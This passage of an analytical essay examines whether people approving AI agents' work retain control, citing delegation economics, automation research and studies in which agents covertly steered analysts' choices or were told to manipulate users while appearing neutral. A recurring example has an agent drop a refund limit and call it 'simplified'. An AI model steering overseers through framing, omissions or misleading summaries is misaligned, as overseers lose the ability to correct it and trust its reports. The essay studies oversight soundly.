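| Stronger agent; *α* is 0.2, and the approver knows it | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

The stronger agent is worth more than the weaker one only when the approver's trust is justified. If the trust is mistaken, the approver ends up with 0.30 with the stronger agent and 0.44 with the weaker one, because the approver examines less of the stronger agent's work.

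We can use the same arithmetic to value the right to refuse. If the approver gives up that right and only looks for an option in case the agent finds none, the net payoff falls by less than 0.01 with the stronger agent and an *α* of 0.9. With an *α* of 0.2 that the approver knows about, it falls from 0.52 to 0.19. The right to refuse is therefore worth very little when the approver's trust is justified and a lot when the approver has discovered that the agent's proposals are bad. An approver who wrongly trusts the agent still has the right but uses it much less.

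### Checking after the work is finished

The formula *E* = 1 − *αe* assumes that the approver investigates while the agent is still working and doesn't know whether the agent will find anything. An engineer who opens the code after the agent has finished already has a proposal. Aghion and Tirole cover this case too, and find that *E* no longer depends on *e*. With the same simplifications, *E* is 1 − *α*, so when *α* is 0.9, the approver chooses an *E* of only 0.1, whether the agent is weak or strong.

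So a sensible approver of finished work checks less if the agent's proposals are more often suitable, not merely because the agent completes more tasks. An agent whose code contains fewer faults makes suitable proposals more often, so better agents still lead to less checking, but through their effect on *α*.

People who wait for the finished work may also have too little time to check it. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the annual report or thesis if they get involved only when it arrives.

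### What an approver does not know

The approver in the model knows *α*, but an engineer has to estimate it. Checks can correct a bad estimate if the tasks repeat. Over 100 tasks, an approver with an *E* of 0.145 properly checks about 14 of the stronger agent's proposals. One or two of them will be unsuitable if *α* is 0.9, but about 11 will be if *α* is 0.2, and the approver will soon notice. This works only if a check reveals the fault and later tasks resemble earlier ones. A new version of the agent, or a type of fault that the checks miss, can make the approver's experience misleading.

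Satisfaction with the results is a poor substitute for checking them. Anthropic had agents buy and sell goods for volunteers, who each had a budget of 100 dollars and took no part until they exchanged the goods at the end. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reported that the people who got worse deals because of a weaker model did not notice.

The model also omits harmful proposals. In Aghion and Tirole's basic version, the agent's preferred option never leaves the approver worse off than doing nothing, whereas the rewritten refund code can cost the retailer a lot of money. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) uses a version that allows for harm. A subordinate finds an idea, and the manager may investigate it and reject it if it would do damage. A manager who has learned nothing about the idea accepts it,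 as long as such ideas are beneficial on average.

Suppose that 95 of 100 proposals gain the retailer 1 each, and the other five cost it 10 each. The average gain across all 100 is 0.45, so an uninformed approver accepts them all. Rejecting the five bad proposals would raise that average to 0.95. The benefit of checking equals the losses it prevents, so an approver who rarely finds a fault may still have good reason to check.

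### Asking for evidence

The model understates the power of an uninformed approver in one respect, as Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote. Suppose one option would harm the approver, and the subordinate can supply evidence that the approver can verify at no cost. The approver can then obtain information about the proposal by refusing to ratify anything until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful option.

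The engineer could do the same by refusing to merge the refund code until the agent supplies a test that requests too large a refund and shows that the system rejects it. The agent may write the test itself, provided that the engineer runs it and can see that it tests the right thing. The engineer then does not have to read all 2,400 lines. Premise 2 is therefore too strong if "judge independently" means working through the whole proposal alone. The person approving only needs evidence that would have been different if the proposal had been bad, and the ability to verify that evidence.

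But the engineer has to know that a limit exists and think to ask about it. Knowing about refunds may help more here than knowing about code. Anthropic found that people with expertise in a task's subject succeed more often with Claude Code and recover more easily from errors, and that coding skill does not have the same effect. Even an expert's questions do not protect against a fault the expert has not thought of.

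### Options, order, summary and omissions

In the model, an informed approver can ignore the agent altogether. In practice, approvers learn much of what they know about a proposal from the agent. The model partly allows for this, since the subordinate chooses which findings to pass on.

Behavioural scientists use the term "choice architecture" for the way in which someone frames or presents options to a person, as PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* explains. A default or a highlighted button can steer people without taking any option away. An agent that prepares a decision controls much of this architecture. It can affect the engineer's decision about the refund code in several ways:

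- **The options it lists.** The agent offers to merge the rewrite or discard it. It does not offer to merge the tidier code with the limit put back.
- **Their order.** The agent lists the files with renamed variables first and the refund rule last. An engineer with ten minutes may never get to the rule.
- **The summary.** The agent reports that it has simplified the refund code and that all tests pass. Both statements are true, but "simplified" covers the removal of the limit.
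- **Omissions.** The agent doesn't mention that no test covers the limit.

The engineer could verify each of the agent's statements and still not find out that the limit is gone.

An agent can influence a decision without anyone having planned it, and it may be passing on someone else's influence. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested how defaults, suggestions and highlighted information affect agents' choices. According to PsyPost, misleading nudges affected AI models far more than people. If an agent picks a supplier because a website made that supplier the default, the approver may be accepting the website's choice without having seen the site.

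Developers can also design an agent to steer people's decisions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), researchers instructed an agent to steer users away from the best of four options. They told it to discuss all the options in a balanced way and appear neutral throughout, and they gave it a description of the user's personality. The agent earned 100 points if the user came to prefer a secretly chosen option, 50 for either of two others, and none for the best one. Checking whether the agent had covered every option would not reveal the steering.

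Aghion and Tirole also work out when a subordinate gains by keeping a superior uninformed. An informed superior picks the project that suits the superior best, and the subordinate can expect a share *β* (beta) of the benefit their own favourite would bring. An uninformed superior lets the subordinate have that favourite, but only if the subordinate has found it, which happens with probability *e*. So a subordinate who could make checking easier has a reason to do so if *β* is greater than *e*, and a reason not to if *β* is smaller. When the two want nearly the same things, with a *β* of 0.9, a subordinate who finds a project half the time gains from an informed superior, but a more able one who finds a project 95 percent of the time loses slightly. This incentive matters for an AI agent only if training has made it pursue the acceptance of its own proposals.

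### An experiment with hidden preferences

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin measured how much an agent can influence experts who have the final say. Pistillo and colleagues report as the main result that, in 86 percent of cases, people chose the option their agent had been covertly assigned to favour. The study came out on 27 October, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

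Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes a study that recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, which means working out from data what causes what. Fifty of them used Claude Code and 11 chose to work without an agent. They assessed an advisory programme for farms run by a fictional cooperative and recommended whether to expand it or end it. Each analyst made four choices, each between two reasonable methods, such as whether to measure productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.

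A coin toss decided which method the agent would favour in each choice, and the analysts did not know this. The agent had to argue for its assigned method without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it. Without the agent's influence, the analysts' choices would have matched the coin about half the time. They matched it 92 percent of the time for the measure of productivity, 90 percent for the weighting of the data, 82 percent for the method of comparison and 81 percent for the choice of farms to include, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

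On average, 86 percent of analysts chose a method when the agent favoured it, and about 14 percent chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The coin toss that decided which method the agent favoured therefore shifted their choices by about 72 percentage points. Even analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent argued against it, compared with 6 percent when the agent agreed with them.

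Few of the analysts acknowledged the agent's influence. In at least one of their explanations, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent named it as the source. In the final questionnaire, 52 percent said the recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. Yet according to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as the others.

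People also misreport influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it. An approver's claim to have made up their own mind is therefore weak evidence that they did.

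The analysts' final recommendation depended much less on the agent. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54 percent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-sided, which makes a significant result easier to obtain. The researchers suggest the effect was smaller because the analysts by then had numerical results to compare with a set threshold, a 3 to 4 percent rise in productivity. The agent had not chosen this threshold, which apparently limited its influence, although it had already influenced the methods that produced the results.

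TecnoAndroid objects that people don't give up their intellectual autonomy by following a convincing and methodologically sound argument. This is a fair defence of the analysts, since both methods were reasonable and the experiment doesn't show that they would have accepted a faulty analysis. But it doesn't establish that they controlled the choice of method. Most of them would have argued for the other method if the coin had landed the other way. Analysts who had no view perhaps had no reasons of their own for the outcome to track, but those who had one gave it up more often than not when the agent argued against it.

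The researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, and they warn that the influence in everyday work may be weaker. They also tested only one task, as UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes. The agents may have helped in other respects. Analysts with an agent took a median of 65 minutes, and three of the 50 made serious errors. Those without one took a median of 90 minutes, and six of the 11 made serious errors. The people who chose to work alone had less experience on average, so these differences may not be due to the agent.

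Outside the laboratory, an agent may have preferences that nobody assigned to it. *Value leakage* describes language models whose estimates shifted towards a result they had a reason to favour, while their answers presented the estimates as the most accurate. However, a reader who had the published data reanalysed reported in a comment on the paper that the size of one of these shifts varied about fivefold with the wording of the question. The reader also doubted that a difference in behaviour is enough to show that a model has values.

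Pistillo and colleagues cite Aghion and Tirole for a general rule that people tend to ratify what an agent proposes, and they treat the 86 percent as an instance of it. But Aghion and Tirole's approver ratifies because they lack information, while the analysts had the data, the training and over an hour to work on the task, and took a larger part in it than an approver does. The analysts could judge the methods independently, and most of the time they still reached the conclusion the agent was steering them toward. Under Premise 2, control requires the ability to judge, and this holds if that ability includes verifying evidence. But the experiment suggests that the ability is not enough, because people can have it and still adopt the agent's reasons as their own.

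### Approval as a training signal

An approver's decisions can also influence later versions of the agent. Developers often train AI systems to produce more of the kinds of output that people accepted or rated highly. If a developer uses approvals in this way, the agent learns to produce whatever gets approved, which includes both good work and work that merely looks good to someone who has not examined it.

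Suppose that approvers examine one proposal in five and always discover whether it is sound. They judge the rest by the summary, accepting every proposal with a polished summary and 70 percent of those with a plain one. Overall, they approve 76 percent of sound proposals with plain summaries and 80 percent of faulty proposals with polished ones. They approve all sound proposals with polished summaries, so training does not reward the fault itself. But polishing the summary of a faulty proposal raises its approval rate more than repairing the fault would. If approvers examined half the proposals, repairing the fault would raise the rate more.

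Chat systems provide some indirect evidence that people can approve of answers that are against their interests. Anthropic's researchers searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment. The Decoder's *Daddy, Master, Guru* explains that a conversation is disempowering if it could impair people's ability to form accurate beliefs, make value judgments that are really theirs, or act on their own values. For instance, a user might ask whether their partner is manipulative, and the system might say yes without asking anything further. According to Illingworth (2026), in *The AI You Like Most Is the One Taking Over Your Decisions*, users rated the disempowering conversations most highly. Severe cases were rare, and a user who likes an answer in a chat is not in the same position as an engineer who approves code. But a developer who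 trained a system on such ratings would reinforce the behaviour that worried the researchers.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, *α* does not depend on *E*, how much the approver checks. But it can come to depend on *E* if the agent is trained on approvals. When approvers refuse proposals after actually examining them, the agent learns to avoid the faults they found. If approvers check less because they trust the agent, the next version learns less from its faults and more from how its proposals look, and that trust may no longer be justified.

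## What supervisors lose when they stop doing the work

According to premise 3, people who take little part in the work lose the ability to judge it independently. Engineers worried about this in industrial plants and cockpits decades before people began approving code from AI agents. The classic argument is in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on the people who supervise automated plants.

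### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a result that is the direct opposite of what people expected. When designers regard operators as unreliable, they automate as much of a plant as they can. The operator then has to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Usually this means watching the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced. Both jobs require abilities that operators used to maintain by running the plant themselves.

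The most obvious loss is manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched for a long time may become a beginner again. Yet operators usually take over after something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

An engineer who can refuse a faulty change to the refund code doesn't need to take over in this sense. For approvers, Bainbridge's points about knowledge matter more. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop a working understanding of a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly,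 an engineer who has only ever approved refund code reviews an agent's version without the experience that a predecessor gained from years of writing it.

Operators also need to know the current state of the process. They keep in mind their earlier predictions and decisions about it rather than raw readings, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly must act with much less of this knowledge.

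Vigilance experiments have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Similarly, a coding agent that keeps patching its work until the tests pass may hide how poorly suited the original design was.

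If a company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster and takes more into account than a person, even an alert operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable overall. But if the company didn't trust human judgment to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should trust the same judgment to assess them.

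Bainbridge concludes that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice. She argues mainly from what psychologists knew about memory and attention and gives few measurements of supervisors at work. Later researchers tested how much people lose and which kinds of automation cause the loss.

### Four stages of automation

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers can automate four stages of a task, each to a greater or lesser degree. The refund example shows what an agent does at each stage.

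| Stage | What the agent does with the refund code |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Finds the files that deal with refunds |
| Analysing information | Works out what each file does and where the code repeats itself |
| Choosing an action | Decides to combine two functions and leave out the limit |
| Carrying out the action | Writes the new code and runs the tests |

A designer can automate the early stages and leave the choice to a person. For instance, a program could diagnose a patient and a doctor could then choose the treatment. An agent that works for an approver carries out all four stages.

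Researchers call the difficulty of taking over from automation the out-of-the-loop problem. They attribute it partly to a loss of situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. A 1995 experiment tested this explanation by having people work on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field, which then failed. The researchers varied how much control people kept before the failure. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after it, and the amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

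A meta-analysis from 2014 combined this experiment with 17 others that compared different degrees of automation. Few of the studies reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each study and measured how closely the rankings matched. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to +1. It is positive if results improve with more automation and negative if they get worse. They found an average of:

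- +0.51 for performance while the automation worked, across 16 studies;
- −0.34 for performance after it broke down and people had to do the task themselves, across nine studies;
- −0.29 for situation awareness, across 11 studies.

In the navigation experiment, the figure was −0.84 for both performance after the breakdown and situation awareness. So more automation tended to help while it worked but to harm people's performance once it failed.

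The pattern was stronger in six studies that compared automation of the analysis with automation of the choice. The average rose to +0.68 for normal performance and fell to −0.90 after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who choose an action themselves remember the situation better because they have to think about it. If so, an agent that gathers all the facts about the refund code harms the engineer's understanding less than one that also decides what to change.

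But the figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. One of them, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, compared three aids for a supervisory task with manual control. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, but people using the most highly automated one had trouble returning to manual control.

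Other results suggest the opposite. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which also used a task that changed as people worked on it, found that situation awareness tended to rise with the degree of automation, as did the workload that people reported. According to MITRE, earlier experiments on flying gave mixed results. Some suggested that pilots detected failures better under automatic control, but a five-year series at the University of Illinois consistently found that operators detected them more slowly.

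Jamieson and Skraaning's more basic objection, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis tested anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They add their own experiment in a full-scale simulator, where the situation awareness of licensed nuclear operators increased with automation. Of these five studies, they list only one that measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect among air traffic controllers. They conclude that the meta-analysis may support predictions about simple tasks that students learn in a few hours, but not about complex work.

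This objection shows that nobody has established a general law for experts, but not that experts are safe, since "no effect" in these rankings means only that a study found no statistically significant difference. The meta-analysis also cites a study of airline pilots as an example of performance improving with automation and getting worse when the automation failed, while Jamieson and Skraaning list only the improvement. Direct tests of skilled people in an approval role are therefore more useful than an average over students.

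### Pilots who had to consent

Aviation researchers call automation that cannot act until the pilot agrees "management by consent." In a survey, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred this arrangement to automation that acts unless someone stops it, most often citing control as the reason. Of the pilots surveyed, 78 percent also said that automation had surprised them at some time.

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether consent gave pilots the control they wanted. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a different conflict, and the pilots could refuse the proposed action or intervene.

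The conflicts were of two kinds, both defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, because it breaks a rule or tells the pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but when the automation carries it out, it does less than the pilot expected, more, or something different.

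Pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so consented to actions they should have stopped. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. In the dissertation *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) adds that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation also made detection worse. The latter finding suggests that simply telling approvers to be more suspicious may not help.

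Pilots missed the additional actions because of how they monitor automation. According to Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all their instruments. They check particular readings to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This is efficient, but it gives them no reason to look for anything else. In some aircraft, for example, changing the landing runway makes the flight computer delete all the altitude restrictions it holds for the descent. Pilots don't expect the deletion, so they often don't check for it.

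The missing refund limit is the same kind of fault, since the engineer had asked only for tidier code. Opening the right file might not have been enough to find it. Olson reports a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

The pilots in the consent experiment were trained professionals, but they still failed as approvers of a machine's plans within a single descent, so approvers can fail without years away from the work. This supports premise 3 as a claim about a single task. However, the conflicts in the instructions came from air traffic control, and a pilot flying by hand might have missed some of those too. The implementation conflicts are better evidence, since they could arise only because the automation did the work.

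### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the operator and the car did.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to prevent reactions to false alarms, so the operator heard an alert with about 0.2 seconds left. The operator had spent most of the previous six seconds looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about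 a second before the impact.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one.

The operator, whom Arizona later prosecuted, still knew how to drive and had a working brake and steering wheel, but she could not control the car in those seconds because she was not aware of the road. Watching the road, as her job required, would have kept her aware of it, but Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests that instructions alone would not have kept her attentive for a whole shift.

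Automation does not always have this effect on drivers. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often while the system was on, but others found a mental workload similar to that of manual driving. The operator's position also differed from an approver's. She received no request for consent, so she had to notice for herself that a decision was needed, whereas an engineer who receives an approval request at least knows when to pay attention.

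### Skill lost over months and skill never learned

Awareness can return as soon as a supervisor looks up and has time to think, but a loss of skill lasts longer, and measuring it requires a test without the automation. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test at four medical centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during bowel examinations, and doctors then used it in some examinations but not in others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

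The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without it. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

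If the AI caused this fall, a few months were enough to affect experts who still did the examinations themselves. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random to the periods before and after, so something else may also have changed. There is some evidence that it did, because even doctors with the AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations in the later period, which was also fewer than before. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time. The study is a serious warning about skill loss, but it cannot show how much of the fall was due to the AI.

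Beginners may fail to acquire the skill in the first place. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial at Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete two short tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI help.

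Those who had used AI scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for those who had worked by hand. They finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code), which is close to what an approver has to do. The group without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to resolve them.

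Participants who handed the whole task to the assistant generally did poorly on the quiz, while those who asked it conceptual questions, or had it write code and then asked it to explain that code, did much better. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scores may partly reflect greater curiosity or ability.

Shen and Tamkin's trial gives stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study because it randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI. But it covered about an hour and a single library, and the quiz followed immediately. It doesn't show whether the gap would persist after months of work, or whether the group with AI would have caught fewer faults in an agent's proposals. The assistant was also a chat tool that answered requests, so it left participants more to do than an agent that returns finished work would. A junior engineer who only approves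 an agent's work may therefore learn less than they did.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues apply these concerns to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that extended use of AI systems weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. In their view, effective oversight needs critical judgment, situation awareness and knowledge of the field, which people maintain by looking for evidence, comparing perspectives and solving problems. Agents take over much of that activity, so the people who approve their work become less able to catch the errors that remain.

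On this account, the damage is worst in rare situations that require deep familiarity with the work. A user who relies on an agent while learning a task may never learn it well enough to take over from the agent. Experienced people can be affected too, particularly just outside their specialism, as when a skilled software developer uses an agent to write in a new programming language.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. These developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. They had become distant from code they still had to review, and struggled to find and fix even simple faults. A developer using both shortcuts could miss the refund limit, because the plan might not mention it and no test covers it.

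Some other evidence is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues point to initial findings that people have reduced brain connectivity when they write essays with a language model. One would expect a person's brain to work differently while a tool does part of the task, so this does not establish a lasting loss. Users also report that they struggle to stay attentive, which shows that approving can be tedious, but not how many more faults they miss.

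The slogan also fails to distinguish using AI from overseeing it. The trial and the colonoscopy study tested people who used AI to do a task, not people whose only job was to oversee it. Overseeing could preserve some skill if it involved looking for faults, explaining them and learning whether the explanation was right. An engineer who regularly repairs an agent's code by hand, as developers did in most of the GitHub pull requests that Raida and Hou examined, gets practice that someone who only approves it does not. The thesis is most plausible for approvers who do none of this. Mitchell and colleagues do not regard the decline as inevitable and propose ways to prevent it, including regular work without AI.

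### Adaptation, modest effects and time to think

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents the way they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan with many steps. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

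The second part of that reply is a prediction, and the pilots give a better reason to doubt it. They had adapted by checking only the readings they expected to change, which was sensible on most flights but failed when the automation did something else as well. Experience can therefore make approvers faster without making them better at noticing the unexpected. Adaptation helps when feedback shows approvers what they missed, and an engineer who never hears how much the new code paid out gets no such feedback.

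People can adapt in more useful ways if their employers let them. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Switching let the operators practise, against the company's wishes. The developers who asked the AI to explain its code likewise got more from the AI than a finished task.

Another objection is that the measured effects are modest. Doctors whose detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent could still find adenomas, and developers who scored 50 percent on a quiz had learned something. This objection is correct. The evidence supports the claim that people who do less of the work tend to become worse at judging it, but not that they lose the ability altogether, so premise 3 has to be weakened. The argument then supports only the conclusion that approvers have less control than they would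 if they did the work, and how much less depends on the person and the task.

A small average decline can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an approver remains as good as ever at spotting badly written code but stops noticing when a business rule disappears. If only one fault in 20 is a missing business rule, the approver's overall performance barely changes, even though those faults may cost the retailer more than all the others combined.

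The strongest objection is that people who approve work have more time. Pilots and drivers must respond within seconds or minutes, but a proposal to change the refund code can wait until tomorrow. Bainbridge herself thinks operators can shut a plant down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. The engineer has even longer, because nothing takes effect until the engineer agrees. The evidence from cockpits and cars therefore applies less to people who approve finished work than to people who must step into a process already under way.

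That advantage exists only if the employer allows enough time. Suppose an engineer receives ten proposals a day and needs 15 to 30 minutes to get into each one, as long as Bainbridge's operators took before a shift. Getting oriented would take two and a half to five hours a day, before any detailed checking. An employer that expects ten approvals a day along with other work brings back the time pressure.

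Extra time also makes up for some losses better than others. An engineer with a free afternoon can find out which files the agent changed and why, and so regain much of the awareness that used to come from writing the code. A supervisor who lacks years of experience with refunds can't gain it in an afternoon.

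## How well people judge a proposal at the moment of approval

An approver who did none of the work can still read the result before accepting it. According to Premise 4, this does not restore the ability to judge the work independently. People do miss many faults when they review, for at least four reasons. They may accept the machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence themselves (automation bias). They may stop watching a system closely because it usually works (complacency). They overlook things that seldom occur, even when no machine advises them, and they run out of time. Each cause needs its own remedy. An engineer with ten minutes to review 60 files needs more time, and a warning about bias would help little. But even an extra hour does little if the engineer has already accepted the agent's account of the code.

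### Four causes of missed faults

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, a distinction *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes from earlier research. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. If the engineer missed the refund limit because the agent's report didn't mention it, that was an error of omission.

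*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale. Beside each mammogram they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

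The higher figures come from mammograms with a correct suggestion, which probably helped, so the fall exaggerates the harm of a wrong one. Comparing wrong advice with no advice is fairer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none.

Language models have a similar effect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers passed 122 questions to people because the model had low confidence in its answers. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Its help made people more accurate on the other 46, but people who saw its answers adopted the wrong ones more than half the time.

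Complacency affects where people look, so they can miss a failure even when they have received no advice. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave volunteers a simulated flying job. The volunteers tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in if the system missed a fault. Those whose system had constant reliability noticed 33 percent of its failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability noticed 82 percent. In a second experiment, volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures well. An engineer who approves an agent's work in between other tasks is in the position of the constant-reliability group, particularly if the agent has been steady for months.

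People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they have no machine to rely on. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this with a task similar to searching X-rays of luggage. People missed the object 7 percent of the time when it was in half the images, and 30 percent of the time when it was in one image in a hundred. Searchers who almost always answer "no" learn to answer quickly. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later found that many of these misses disappeared if people could correct their previous answer, so some searchers had apparently seen the object just after pressing the wrong key.

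Lack of time is the easiest cause to understand, though good experiments on it tend to be small. Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and then at about twice that speed. The radiologists missed something major in 6 of 60 readings at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed.

The engineer with the refund code had to read four changed lines a second, or 14,400 an hour. SmartBear, a company that sells code review tools, studied 2,500 reviews at Cisco and recommended reviewing fewer than 500 lines an hour. At 500 lines an hour, the refund code would take almost five hours. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. Reviewing a week of that output at the same rate would take 20 to 40 hours.

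### Permission prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of these prompts, and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. But it also reported that users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work, so they are evidently able to say no. Perhaps a plan is easier to disagree with because it describes in ordinary language what the agent is about to do, while a prompt may show a single technical command and interrupts the user in the middle of something else.

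The newer post also describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

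Mitchell and colleagues offer an explanation from psychology. People make routine decisions quickly and automatically and do not easily switch to slow, deliberate analysis in the middle of a task. Noticing a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones requires this switch.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automatic check that can replace the human approver. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it let through, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

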